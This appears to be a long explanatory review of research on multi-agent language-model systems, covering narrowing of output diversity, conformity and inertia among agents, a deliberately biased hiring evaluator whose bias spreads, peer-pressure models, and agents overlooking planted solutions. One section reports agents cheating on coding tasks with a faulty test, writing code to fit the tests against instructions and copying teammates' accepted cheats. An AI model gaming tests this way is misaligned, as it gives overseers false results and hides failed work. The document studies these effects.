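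### How much of the sameness builds up over time

Agents can keep exploring while staying at a constant distance from where they started, just as a person walking in a circle stays equally far from its centre. The distance of 0.192 also depends on averaging over ten rounds of conversation, and averages of many messages differ less than the messages themselves do. When Kong and colleagues compared single messages in a related set of runs, the 92nd message was at a distance of 0.458 from the first.

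Measures that don't use the starting point give better evidence of narrowing. Kong and colleagues fitted a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to all 15 long runs. The effective number of topics per ten rounds fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, and the leading topic's share rose from 71% to 84%. The spread of topics narrowed in all 60 variations of the analysis they tried, which used different numbers of topics and different random starts.

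The Vendi Score fell much less. Kong and colleagues divided it by the number of items and got 0.716 for the first third of the runs and 0.696 for the last third, which means ten random pieces of text were as varied as 7.2 completely different pieces at first and 7.0 later. But each piece was only 16 tokens long, about a sentence, and sentences on one subject can differ a great deal. An earlier version of the paper, with three of the models, used whole messages instead. Thirty messages were as varied as about 4.0 completely different ones in the first 100 rounds and 2.8 in the last 100, a fall of about 30%.

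Kong and colleagues also tracked words that were rare at the beginning. After 200 rounds, 17.4% of these still appeared, compared with 92.2% of initially common words. They take this as a sign that unlikely output dies out. However, a word that averages one appearance per five blocks of text has an 18% chance of appearing in the last block (1 − e^−0.2), even if the agents' vocabulary never changes. A comparison with human conversations of the same length would show how much of the loss is unusual.

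In 2,000 Reddit discussion threads, the average embedding distance between the first comment and the 92nd was 0.748, compared with 0.458 for the agents' messages. Agents write longer messages, which can affect embeddings, but a gap remained after adjustment for length.

The gap between Reddit users and agents shrank as the conversations went on, from 0.41 at the second message to 0.29 by the 92nd. At the second message, the distance was 0.690 on Reddit and 0.283 for the agents. If accumulated history were the main reason agents stay closer to their starting point than people do, the gap should start small and widen. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as the agents' shared training and prompts, or the agents' habit of answering the previous message, whereas Reddit users often answer the original post.

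Kong and colleagues gave groups of agents six questions from Reddit and compared 20,000 tokens of each discussion with 20,000 tokens of the corresponding human thread. Diversity, measured as the Vendi Score divided by the number of items, was 0.562 for people and 0.249 for agents. The human threads had more participants, and adjusting for this reduced the gap from 0.313 to 0.225. The agents' discussions were narrow from the beginning and became only slightly narrower, with their score falling by 0.015 between the early and late parts while the human score rose by 0.025.

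### Thirteen attempts to widen the range

Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of change to the system, usually in three runs of 200 rounds per model. The table shows how each change affected the average distance from the start of a run and the average distance between separate runs. Positive numbers mean more variety. Where they tested several models or settings, the table gives the lowest and highest results.

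| Change | Distance from the start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0, 0.5, 1.2 or 2 | −0.15 to +0.06 | −0.34 to +0.09 |
| Messages of up to 1,500 tokens | −0.05 to +0.06 | −0.20 to −0.02 |
| No long-term memory | lower | −0.18 |
| More varied retrieval from memory | −0.07 to +0.03 | −0.19 to −0.03 |
| Six other prompts | −0.11 to +0.09 | −0.22 to +0.03 |
| Three different models together | −0.01 | −0.09 |
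| Two "uncensored" models | −0.04 to +0.01 | −0.11 to +0.10 |
| Less tendency to agree | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Penalty for resembling recent messages | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning for diversity | +0.40 | +0.26 |
| One, five or ten agents | −0.08 to +0.08 | −0.28 to +0.22 |
| Two other agent frameworks | −0.13 to +0.20 | −0.26 to +0.05 |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | +0.05 | −0.02 |

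Raising the temperature increased the number of different words but not the range of meanings. At a temperature of 2, Phi-4 stayed closer to its starting point than at 0.9, and its separate runs were much more alike. This may be because the text was very random, and averaging jumbled words into an embedding can make different texts look similar.

In a test on GPT-4o-mini alone, Kong and colleagues switched off the retrieval of old material but kept the most recent rounds in the context. Each agent could still read and continue what it had just written, so this was only a partial test of the loop. Both measures of variety fell, which suggests that the older memories had been adding variety.

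Mixing GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in one group did not help either. Late in the runs, the mixed group's distance from its start was 0.249, compared with 0.219 for a group made up only of DeepSeek-V3 and 0.405 for one made up only of Phi-4. A town whose shops use different models could therefore end up less varied than one where every shop uses the most varied of those models.

One prompt cast the agents as an explorer, a critic and a keeper of separate lines of thought, and told them not to converge. The prompt made conversations significantly less varied on both measures for GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4. It also told all three agents to brainstorm about research, which may have limited an open conversation to a single subject. A simpler instruction to diversify moved conversations further from where they started in all four models tested.

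Reducing the agents' tendency to agree had almost no effect on the plateau. Kong and colleagues altered the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that its preference for answers matching a user's stated views fell by 58%. The change had side effects, such as the altered model beginning its answer with "No" when asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, before calling the statement a fact. Still, the result makes it less likely that politeness causes the plateau.

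The two uncensored models are weak evidence about training because both had been through plenty of it after the base model, including further training by hobbyists for role-play and fiction. Kong and colleagues therefore conclude only that safety training has not been shown to be necessary. Real base models would be a better test, since Asvin G. and Lindsey found the extra certainty about a model's own text only after fine-tuning.

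A method that penalised tokens leading towards recent messages also failed, and made separate runs more alike. A plausible reason for the similarity, apart from any effect of the penalty, is that the method always took the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

Reinforcement learning produced the only significant increases. Kong and colleagues rewarded Qwen-7B for moving away from its recent and early messages, and it learned to write nonsense that mixed fragments of code with several languages. Each run settled on different nonsense tokens, which increased the distance between runs. The gain within runs fell to 0.09 and was no longer significant when measured from the second ten rounds instead of the first. Text can therefore have a large distance between embeddings without being usefully diverse.

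The other changes produced no significant increase, but with three runs per condition, random variation is large and could hide a useful one. The instruction to diversify raised GPT-4o-mini's distance by 0.089, nearly half the average late distance of 0.192 in the long runs, yet this was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Phi-4's distance rose by 0.200 when it ran in AutoGen, another framework for running several agents, and this was not significant either. The experiments are good evidence against a simple fix that works for every model, but they could easily have missed a moderate effect in one of them.

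### Unrelated text as a stand-in for an event

The last change in the table comes closest to an event such as the bridge closure. In three runs with GPT-4o-mini, Kong and colleagues added a passage of unrelated text to the agents' prompts every 30 rounds, but never wrote the passages into the agents' memory. The conversations moved away briefly and then returned. Outside the disturbed periods, the average distance from the start was 0.203, about the same as in undisturbed runs.

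The supplementary note does not say how many rounds the effect lasted, but an earlier version of the experiment, with five passages near the beginning of the run, gives a rough idea. The distance from the start averaged 0.444 while the passages were present and 0.195 over the ten measurements after the last passage. The effect must have faded within the first few of those measurements, or the average would have been higher.

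The agents' output changed at once, so they did not ignore the event. Going back to the earlier subject after an irrelevant interruption is what a competent agent should do. The passages also disappeared from the prompt and gave the agents no reason to change their plans. A closed bridge, by contrast, continues to matter, because the notice may stay up in the square and, even if it doesn't, every morning the cart fails to arrive.

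### Agents that receive observations

The agents in these conversations had no outside world to observe. Nearly everything new in their context came from themselves or each other, so little drew them away from their earlier subjects, and they had no task that would have made staying on those subjects a mistake. An agent running a shop also receives outside input, such as customer requests, prices and notices. How well the results carry over to such an agent depends on how strongly this input competes with its past output.

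In a small test of this, Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a current state and an unfinished plan, followed by one message from the environment. In one case, a warehouse robot was due to carry a fragile package through corridor B. The message was either a report that all was going well, a warning that a cart was blocking the corridor and the robot's grip was unstable, or a string of random characters. Both the warning and the random characters raised the branching factor of the model's next output compared with the good news. The increase was smallest, and sometimes close to zero, in the models with the most preference training.

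So an unexpected observation can widen the range of likely outputs after past output has narrowed it. But random characters did this too, so a higher branching factor doesn't prove that the model has understood the problem. A low one doesn't prove that it has missed the problem either, because a model that immediately works out that the robot must take another corridor would also have few likely next steps. Yang and colleagues measured only the spread of the next output, and they tested only a single message with four kinds of scenario.

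A harness can weaken the loop by showing the agent less of its own past. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines long tasks in which models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Telling the model to check its work did not fully solve this. Keeping only the latest turns in the context improved Gemma 3 12B's performance, and shorter histories worked better. However, that task never required information from far back. A shop agent that sees only the last three days would no longer have the day 10 notice in its context by day 14. Dropping the old plans from the context and keeping the notices would be safer.

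## How exchange between agents produces agreement and inertia

So far the twenty shops have worked alone. If the harness also shows each shop the other shops' plans, those plans enter its context and shift the probabilities of its next outputs, much as its own old plans do. The shops can then become more alike than their shared model and prompts would make them by themselves.

The simplest theory is that each agent averages its own view with its peers' views. Suppose the baker gives the cart a 40% chance of arriving, and the bookseller gives it 80%. If the baker moves to 60%, the bookseller's view has a weight of (60 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.5. Dhayalkar (2026, *Network Topology Does Not Matter*) measured this weight in 73,080 exchanges with eight small open models. Averaging described the exchanges poorly. Some weights were negative, meaning the model moved away from its peer's view.

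The exchanges also tended to push a group's average belief in one direction. A push of 2 percentage points per round takes a group from 30% belief in a claim to certainty in 35 rounds, whether or not the claim is true. When Dhayalkar simulated populations of 10,000 agents with the measured rules, the populations for four of the eight models became confident of false claims. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

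### Workers, an orchestrator and three metrics

Ganesh and colleagues studied exchange in a common arrangement of several worker agents and one orchestrator. In each round, every worker receives the task and the current state of the discussion, and returns a numerical score with a written comment. The orchestrator combines these into a new shared state, which the harness sends to all the workers for the next round. In the first round, no worker has seen another's score.

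They defined three metrics on the scores:

- **Conformity:** the variance of the workers' scores falls from one round to the next.
- **Polarisation:** the mean score moves closer to the nearest end of the scale.
- **Inertia:** the mean changes less than it did in the round before. If r̄(t) is the mean in round t, then |r̄(t+2) − r̄(t+1)| < |r̄(t+1) − r̄(t)|.

Here is an invented example in which four agents score a job candidate from 1 to 5.

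| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Experience | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Impact | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Operational readiness | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 |
| Variance | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Distance from mean to nearest end | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Change in mean | – | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The variance falls in both later rounds, so the panel shows conformity. It also shows polarisation, because the mean moves closer to 5, and inertia, because the mean rises by 0.5 and then by only 0.25.

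Inertia in this sense is a property of the group's mean, not of any one agent. For example, two agents could swap scores without moving the mean. Conformity and polarisation also overlap near the ends of the scale, because the members of a panel with a mean of 4.9 out of 5 have almost no room to disagree.

### Code, hiring and peer review

Ganesh and colleagues applied the metrics to three kinds of work. They ran every setup in ten trials of five rounds each, with a different random seed for each trial.

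| | Code | Hiring | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 280 prompts that tend to produce insecure code | 200 résumés in 40 versions each | 1,950 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference |
| Workers | Reviewers for security, efficiency, correctness and readability | Evaluators for subject knowledge, experience, impact and operational readiness | A pragmatist, a theorist and an empiricist |
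| Orchestrator | The agent that writes and revises the code | None; the harness joins the comments together | A meta-reviewer who summarises, with an author who replies |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |

In most setups, the variance fell to about half its starting value or less. The last change in the mean was less than a fifth as large as the first. Polarisation was weaker, at most about half a point, and weakest in hiring. The same trends appeared in 23 setups that each used a single model.

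The instructions probably explain some of the conformity in hiring. In the first round, each evaluator scores the candidate from its own speciality. From the second round on, the evaluators are told to give an overall hiring score that takes the panel's reasoning into account. Their scores should differ less when all four are answering the same question, even if none of them defers to the others.

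Review cut the overall rate of security flaws in code by up to half. But some flaws, such as sending a user to a web address without checking it, became more common in the code that reviewers approved. This was partly because the generator kept introducing them and partly because the reviewers became more lenient. Several of these flaws became more common under different models, so companies using different models could still ship the same weakness.

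In peer review, the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated research areas widened over the rounds, and the models largely agreed on which areas did badly. Ganesh and colleagues interpret this as a preference that strengthens through discussion. That is plausible, but submissions in some areas may really be weaker, in which case careful discussion might also widen the gap.

### The biased evaluator

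The hiring experiment includes a test in which one agent is deliberately biased. The 40 versions of each résumé have the same work history and differ only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which hint at one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. For example, one version describes a lacrosse captain who likes golf, and another a soccer captain who follows Liga MX. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed the intended group from these details every time.

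For two rounds, one of the four evaluators received a prompt with a hidden ranking of the groups, based on stereotypes about the occupation. The prompt told the agent to infer the candidate's group and read ambiguous evidence in favour of the higher-ranked groups. The agent also had to justify its score in purely professional terms, avoid words such as "perhaps", and argue with colleagues who scored differently. The researchers then replaced this prompt with the ordinary one.

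The bias, measured as the score gap in the stereotyped direction, spread quickly to the other three evaluators and remained after the biased prompt was gone. In a further test with one Qwen model, a longer period of bias led to more lasting bias, and bias in the early rounds affected the final score far more than the same bias in later rounds.

After the researchers removed the biasing prompt, the agent's earlier arguments remained in the discussion. Each evaluator's prompt includes the panel's discussion so far, with an instruction to find its own name there and recall its earlier position. The formerly biased agent therefore reads its biased arguments as a record of what it thinks. The other evaluators read them as a colleague's confident professional opinion, and nothing in the discussion indicates otherwise.

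The persistence of the bias is a problem for anyone who runs such a panel, but it is not a missed event like the bridge closure, because the résumé and job description stayed the same in every round and the agents could not observe that the biased prompt was gone. A closer test would be to tell the panel in round 3 that one member had been biased, then check whether the scores recovered.

### Resampling, mixed models and group structure

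Ganesh and colleagues looked at two obvious remedies, one of which was random sampling. The scores and the code varied between the ten trials, but the variance within each panel still fell, and the same harms appeared. This is what one would expect, because a new seed changes the panel's first scores, but in every trial the members still read one another's comments and revise towards them.

The other remedy was to mix models. In hiring, for example, each of the four evaluators ran on a different model, and the researchers rotated which one was biased. Conformity, polarisation and inertia appeared in all 16 mixed setups, and the bias still spread. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to blind spots shared by models from different companies. That explanation fits the code results well, because different models often make the same errors. The hiring bias may have a simpler explanation, which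 is that all four models respond to a persuasive colleague in the transcript.

Changing who reads what, and when, seems more promising. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of organising their groups of proposal-writing agents. Groups of early-career researchers without a senior member produced the most varied proposals (Vendi Score 8.08), while experts from different fields produced the least varied (4.65), even though that group was designed to bring together varied expertise. A language-model judge rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

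Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to authority, but seniority alone can't be the cause, because senior personas produced more varied proposals than junior ones when all members spoke as equals. The combination of expertise with hierarchy or fixed roles seems to matter.

When agents wrote down ideas before reading anyone else's, their discussions began with more variety than ordinary ones. Splitting the group into subgroups increased variety midway through the discussion and kept criticism going for longer. With the reasoning model o1-mini, however, subgroups appeared to reduce variety, so whether this remedy works may depend on the model.

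The first of these changes would be easy to make in the town. If every shop drafts its plan before it sees the others', each has at least one chance to react to the bridge notice on its own.

Chen and colleagues found that, within a single discussion, the average position of the proposals moved less and less while the proposals spread further apart around it. This resembles inertia without conformity, in that a group can settle on a general direction and keep exploring within it. Separate discussions of the same topic still end up with similar proposals.

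### When a group is right to stop changing its mind

Revisions also shrink when a group correctly settles on an answer, which is the main objection to reading inertia as a failure. Suppose the evidence in a résumé supports a score of 4.5, and a panel that starts at 2.5 closes half of the remaining gap in each round. Its mean goes from 2.5 to 3.5, 4.0, 4.25 and 4.375, so the changes shrink from 1 to 0.125, an eighth of the first. That ratio is well within the range that Ganesh and colleagues report, but this panel does not resist new information. If a letter arrives after round 5 showing that the candidate invented a degree, and the evidence now supports a score of 2, the same rule lowers the mean by 1.19 in one round, more than any earlier change.

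The comparison between early and late bias is better evidence of resistance. If a biased argument faded once its source was gone, late bias would have the larger effect at the end, because it would have less time to fade. Ganesh and colleagues found that early bias had the larger effect, although it also had more rounds in which to spread. A panel should resist a late, biased argument, but the hiring experiment did not test whether it would resist a good argument in the same way.

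Whether groups settle on the right answer depends on the task. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), agents with the correct answer to an objective question had more influence than agents with a wrong one, and the groups became more accurate. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, actions that began with more than half of the probability became even more probable after three rounds of debate, whether they were good or bad. *Debate or Vote* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which debate is expected to leave an agent's belief in the correct answer unchanged if its neighbours believe in that answer as strongly, on average, as it does.

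Tracking the facts themselves is more informative. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke the background of each news story or moral dispute into short facts and marked those that could change a reader's judgement. They gave each agent only some of the facts, then checked which ones still appeared in the agents' messages after each of three rounds. In discussions of the news where agents passed messages along a chain, the retention score for these critical facts fell from about 1 to 0.27 with GPT-4.1, 0.63 with Gemini 3 and 0.71 with Qwen 3.5. The agents' positions converged over the same rounds.

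An agent can leave a fact out of its message and still have it in its context, so that agent may lose less than the message suggests. The omission matters more to the others, who can learn the fact only from messages. If only the baker has seen the notice about the bridge closure and replaces it in the second message with a general remark about supplies, a shop that reads only the latest messages will never learn of the closure.

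Stated agreement can also hide disagreement within the model. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands?" Agents sometimes gave up their own answer when all their peers gave a different one, but their activations still represented the country behind the original answer, in this case Spain. This suggests that an agent can adopt the group's answer while it still has the information needed to reject it. It does not show that the agent secretly kept its opinion, since the model can work out the country from the question alone.

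### Copying in a search task

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, provide good evidence that agreement and success can go together. They adapted a game in which sixteen players search a 101-by-101 grid of cells whose values are hidden. Each cell is worth between 0 and 100 points, and only one is worth 100. In each of fifteen rounds, every player picks a cell and sees the past choices and scores of three neighbours.

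The players were copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. He and colleagues compared them with two Bayesian programs, which use the same observations to estimate the payoff of every cell and then choose by a fixed rule. They also had records of people playing the original game in 2012. A player counted as copying if its choice was within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice.

| | Copying rate | Correlation of copying with payoff | Average distance between players in the last round | Games in which the group found at least 99 points |
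|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 | 2–3 cells | 25–54% |
| Model, told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 | 2–3 cells | 62–76% |
| Bayesian programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 2–3 cells | 91–99% |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | 10 cells | – |

The agents copied more than people and ended up much closer together. Copying alone does not explain their poor search, because the Bayesian programs copied almost as often, ended up just as close together, and did best of all. The Bayesian programs' copying was associated with high payoffs, whereas the default agents' copying was only weakly related to their payoffs. The table has no success rate for people because they played on different landscapes.

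The copying measure also overstates imitation, because a player that finds the peak by itself and stays there next to a neighbour counts as copying in every later round. Much of the default agents' poor performance began before any exchange. In 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, they picked the exact centre of the grid, so sixteen agents learned about only one cell. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, while the choice among eight communication networks changed it by less than 3.

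The landscape never changed, so the experiment does not show how any of these players would react if it did. The Bayesian programs, which were the most successful players, would probably do badly. Once one of them finds the cell worth 100, its rule is to choose that cell for the rest of the game. This is perfect play on a fixed landscape, but if the peak moved, the program would keep choosing the old cell.

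### How following the majority can hide an event

In controlled experiments, most models lean towards the majority, though peer influence seems to be largely absent on Moltbook. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what share of their peers disagreed with them. The agents mostly kept their answers until that share passed a threshold, then switched abruptly. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched when only a minority did.

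De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, fitted a formula to this kind of curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Let m be the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first is

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards the first opinion.

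Under this formula, conformity could hide the bridge closure. Suppose each shop either waits for the cart or orders by boat, with β = 2, and the notice makes every shop lean towards the boat, with h = −0.2. A shop that sees the others evenly divided then orders by boat 69% of the time. But if everyone waited yesterday, m is 1 and the same shop waits 96% of the time. The town settles with about 94% of the shops still waiting, despite each shop's lean towards the boat.

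With a slightly more alarming notice, h = −0.3, a shop that sees an even split orders by boat 77% of the time. Each shop that switches makes the next switch more likely, and the town ends up with about 99% ordering by boat. A small difference in the notice therefore determines whether the town appears to ignore the event or responds almost unanimously. In a town of only twenty, a few chance switches could also eventually set off this shift.

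This assumes that a factual notice acts like a leaning in opinion, which De Marzo and colleagues did not test. They did confirm that groups can stay stuck on the opinion their agents lean against. This was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with ChatGPT.

One of their experiments closely parallels the biased evaluator. They added stubborn agents that always gave the same opinion to a group of 50, and later removed them. On a question about gender and biological sex, 35 stubborn agents shifted the group's opinion, and the shift persisted after they left. On a question about renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents shifted it only while they were present. The ordinary agents had no memory of earlier rounds and saw only the others' current opinions, so those opinions alone were enough to sustain the first shift.

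Larger groups of agents find it harder to agree, at least when the choice is meaningless. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on a study by De Marzo's team in which the largest groups that could reach agreement had around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest size in the study.

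### Conventions and committed minorities

A settled group can change quickly if some of its members change first. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole population was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round.

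The agents responded strongly to their results. In a simpler version with two letters, Llama-3.1-70B repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a first match and switched 97.3% of the time after a first mismatch. The group still favoured one letter, even though agents had no significant preference at the start, because they reacted unevenly to mixed histories and this bias accumulated.

A follow-up paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), found that interaction could reverse the agents' initial preference. The outcome also became more predictable in larger groups. Above a certain size, which varied from 2 agents to about 10,000, a population that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. Testing one agent, or a small group, can therefore give the wrong idea of what a large population will do.

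Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily an established convention could be overturned. After all the agents had settled on one letter, they introduced committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole population ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. In the Llama-3-70B population of 48, 2% is a single agent. With Llama-3.1-70B, the weaker of the two conventions collapsed without any committed agents.

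Some of these populations were slow to change and others changed almost at once, although all were uniform and had long histories of successful agreement. However, agents lost points each time they met a committed agent, and the loss appeared directly in their memory. A bridge notice might have much less effect if ignoring it has no penalty until the shelves are empty.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

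The most dramatic evidence of peer influence comes from 17 experiments on cheating in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

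The agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' code, which showed whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code, so a measure of shared wording could have missed how similar their behaviour was.

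Adding one line to the record to show that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the copying rate from 96% to 68%. Even so, rejecting a cheat gave only weak protection against further cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

Vaid suggests that the accepted label acts as permission to cheat and that the record shows agents how. Both explanations seem to hold. Agents copied cheats much more when these were labelled "accepted", which supports the first. The second would explain why many also copied rejected cheats, since a cheat that passes the faulty test is useful to an agent that has found no other way to pass.

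Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in the three rounds after the first agents saw a single planted cheater's code. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Copying may not explain all of the cheating, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail the test. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

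Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them.

When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, only 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the record labelled it as accepted. Similarly, in the bridge example, if the town's record marks nine mornings of waiting for the cart as successes, a neighbour's warning on the tenth may persuade fewer shops than it would have on the first.

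## How a single agent misses a change

An agent can miss a change without any influence from its peers. Five things have to happen between the closure of the bridge and a sensible plan for day 11. If any of them fails, the baker keeps waiting for the cart.

| Step | What has to happen in the bakery | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence enters the context | The prompt contains the notice or a record of the missing delivery | The agent never looks at the square, or its memory does not return the entry |
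| 2. The agent notices it | The agent's reasoning takes up the notice | The reasoning goes straight to the afternoon discount |
| 3. The agent diagnoses the change | It works out that no cart can cross until the bridge reopens | It concludes that the cart is late |
| 4. The agent revises its plan | It drops the delivery and looks for another route | It asks for the cart again every hour |
| 5. The agent acts | It orders by boat and checks that the order covers its needs | It orders one sack of flour and considers the matter settled |

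Here, noticing something means only that the agent refers to it in its written reasoning or next actions. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time when the previous one has succeeded, the agent responds properly 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Another agent could have the same success rate if it always got the first four steps right but failed at the fifth 41% of the time. These agents need different remedies. For example, a larger notice in the square would help only an agent that fails at one of the first two steps.

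### Whether the evidence enters the context

An agent sees a notice in its prompt automatically, but it sees other evidence of a change only if it looks. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, describe two runs in which GPT-5.5 had to build a Java application. The researchers had added a setting that pointed to a missing file, so the application built normally but crashed when started. In one run, the agent started the application, read the error and fixed the setting. In the other, it stopped after confirming that the application file existed, so it never saw the error.

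Bandit tasks measure how readily an agent retries an option it has given up. In a two-armed bandit, a player repeatedly picks one of two options that pay out with unknown probabilities. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran 200 games of 100 rounds for each model and setting. At a temperature of 0, when one option paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, DeepSeek switched after 2% of losses, Gemini-2.5 after 1% and GPT-4.1 after 10%. When both options paid 25% of the time, each model picked the same option in 80% or more of the rounds in at least 90% of its games.

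The payoffs never changed, so this rigidity did little harm. When two options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one a player chooses, and when one is better, the player should usually stay with it after a loss. But if the two options swapped payoffs, the player's current option might now lose 75% of the time. A player that switches after only 2% of losses would then take about 67 rounds on average to try the other one (1 / (0.75 × 0.02)).

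That assumes the switching rate stays the same, which it may not. The researchers also fitted a learning model, in which the player keeps an estimated value V for each option and, after each reward r, updates the chosen one:

V ← V + A(r − V).

The player tries the other option with probability 1 / (1 + e^(τ(V_current − V_other))), where V is an option's estimated value and τ measures how strictly the player follows these estimates. The researchers estimated τ at almost exactly 5 in nearly every setting. With the current option valued at 0.75 and an untried one at 0, the player tries the other about 2% of the time. If the current option worsens and its estimated value falls to 0.25, this rises to about 22%, so the player would soon re-check. But 5 was the highest value of τ the researchers allowed, so the true value may be higher, which would make re-checking rarer.

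### Whether the agent notices and uses it

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested the second step by placing solutions to tasks where agents could find them. For Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld (everyday jobs such as sending messages through apps), they added a command whose documentation stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They define environmental curiosity as the ability to recognise and investigate observations that are relevant but unexpected.

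Their two measures separate seeing from using. Discovery is the share of attempts in which one of the agent's commands brings the solution into its context, if only as a file name in a list. Interaction is the share in which the agent then refers to it in a command, for example to open the file. Both can also describe several attempts at once. If c of n attempts interact, the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from them does so is

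interaction@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 interactions in 10 attempts, interaction@1 is 40% and interaction@3 is 1 − 20/120 ≈ 83%.

| | Discovered (%) | Interacted (%) | Interacted, as a share of discovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 46 |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 18 |
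| SWE-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11 |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover. This holds for AppWorld and SWE-Bench, but on Terminal-Bench GLM-4.7 followed up nearly two thirds of the solutions it discovered.

With gpt-oss-120b, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased interaction from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from 1% to 17% on SWE-Bench, but interaction stayed near zero on AppWorld. Telling the agent to investigate every file it found raised interaction on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. It also raised success on the ordinary tasks, which had no planted solution, from 40% to 44.5%. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 made no difference.

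When gpt-oss-120b was given a dedicated file editor as well as the command line, its interaction on SWE-Bench fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one harness and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another, although it completed more tasks in both. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing without first looking around.

Another explanation is that an agent may leave a planted solution alone because using it looks like cheating. Engländer and colleagues had a second model read what the agent wrote in the three turns after each discovery and classify the cases where the agent never used the solution. This judge found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. But the judge had no category for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. Such an agent could have been classified under "preferred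 its own approach" or, if it didn't state its reason, under "mentioned the solution but did nothing", which held 44.6% of cases for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench.

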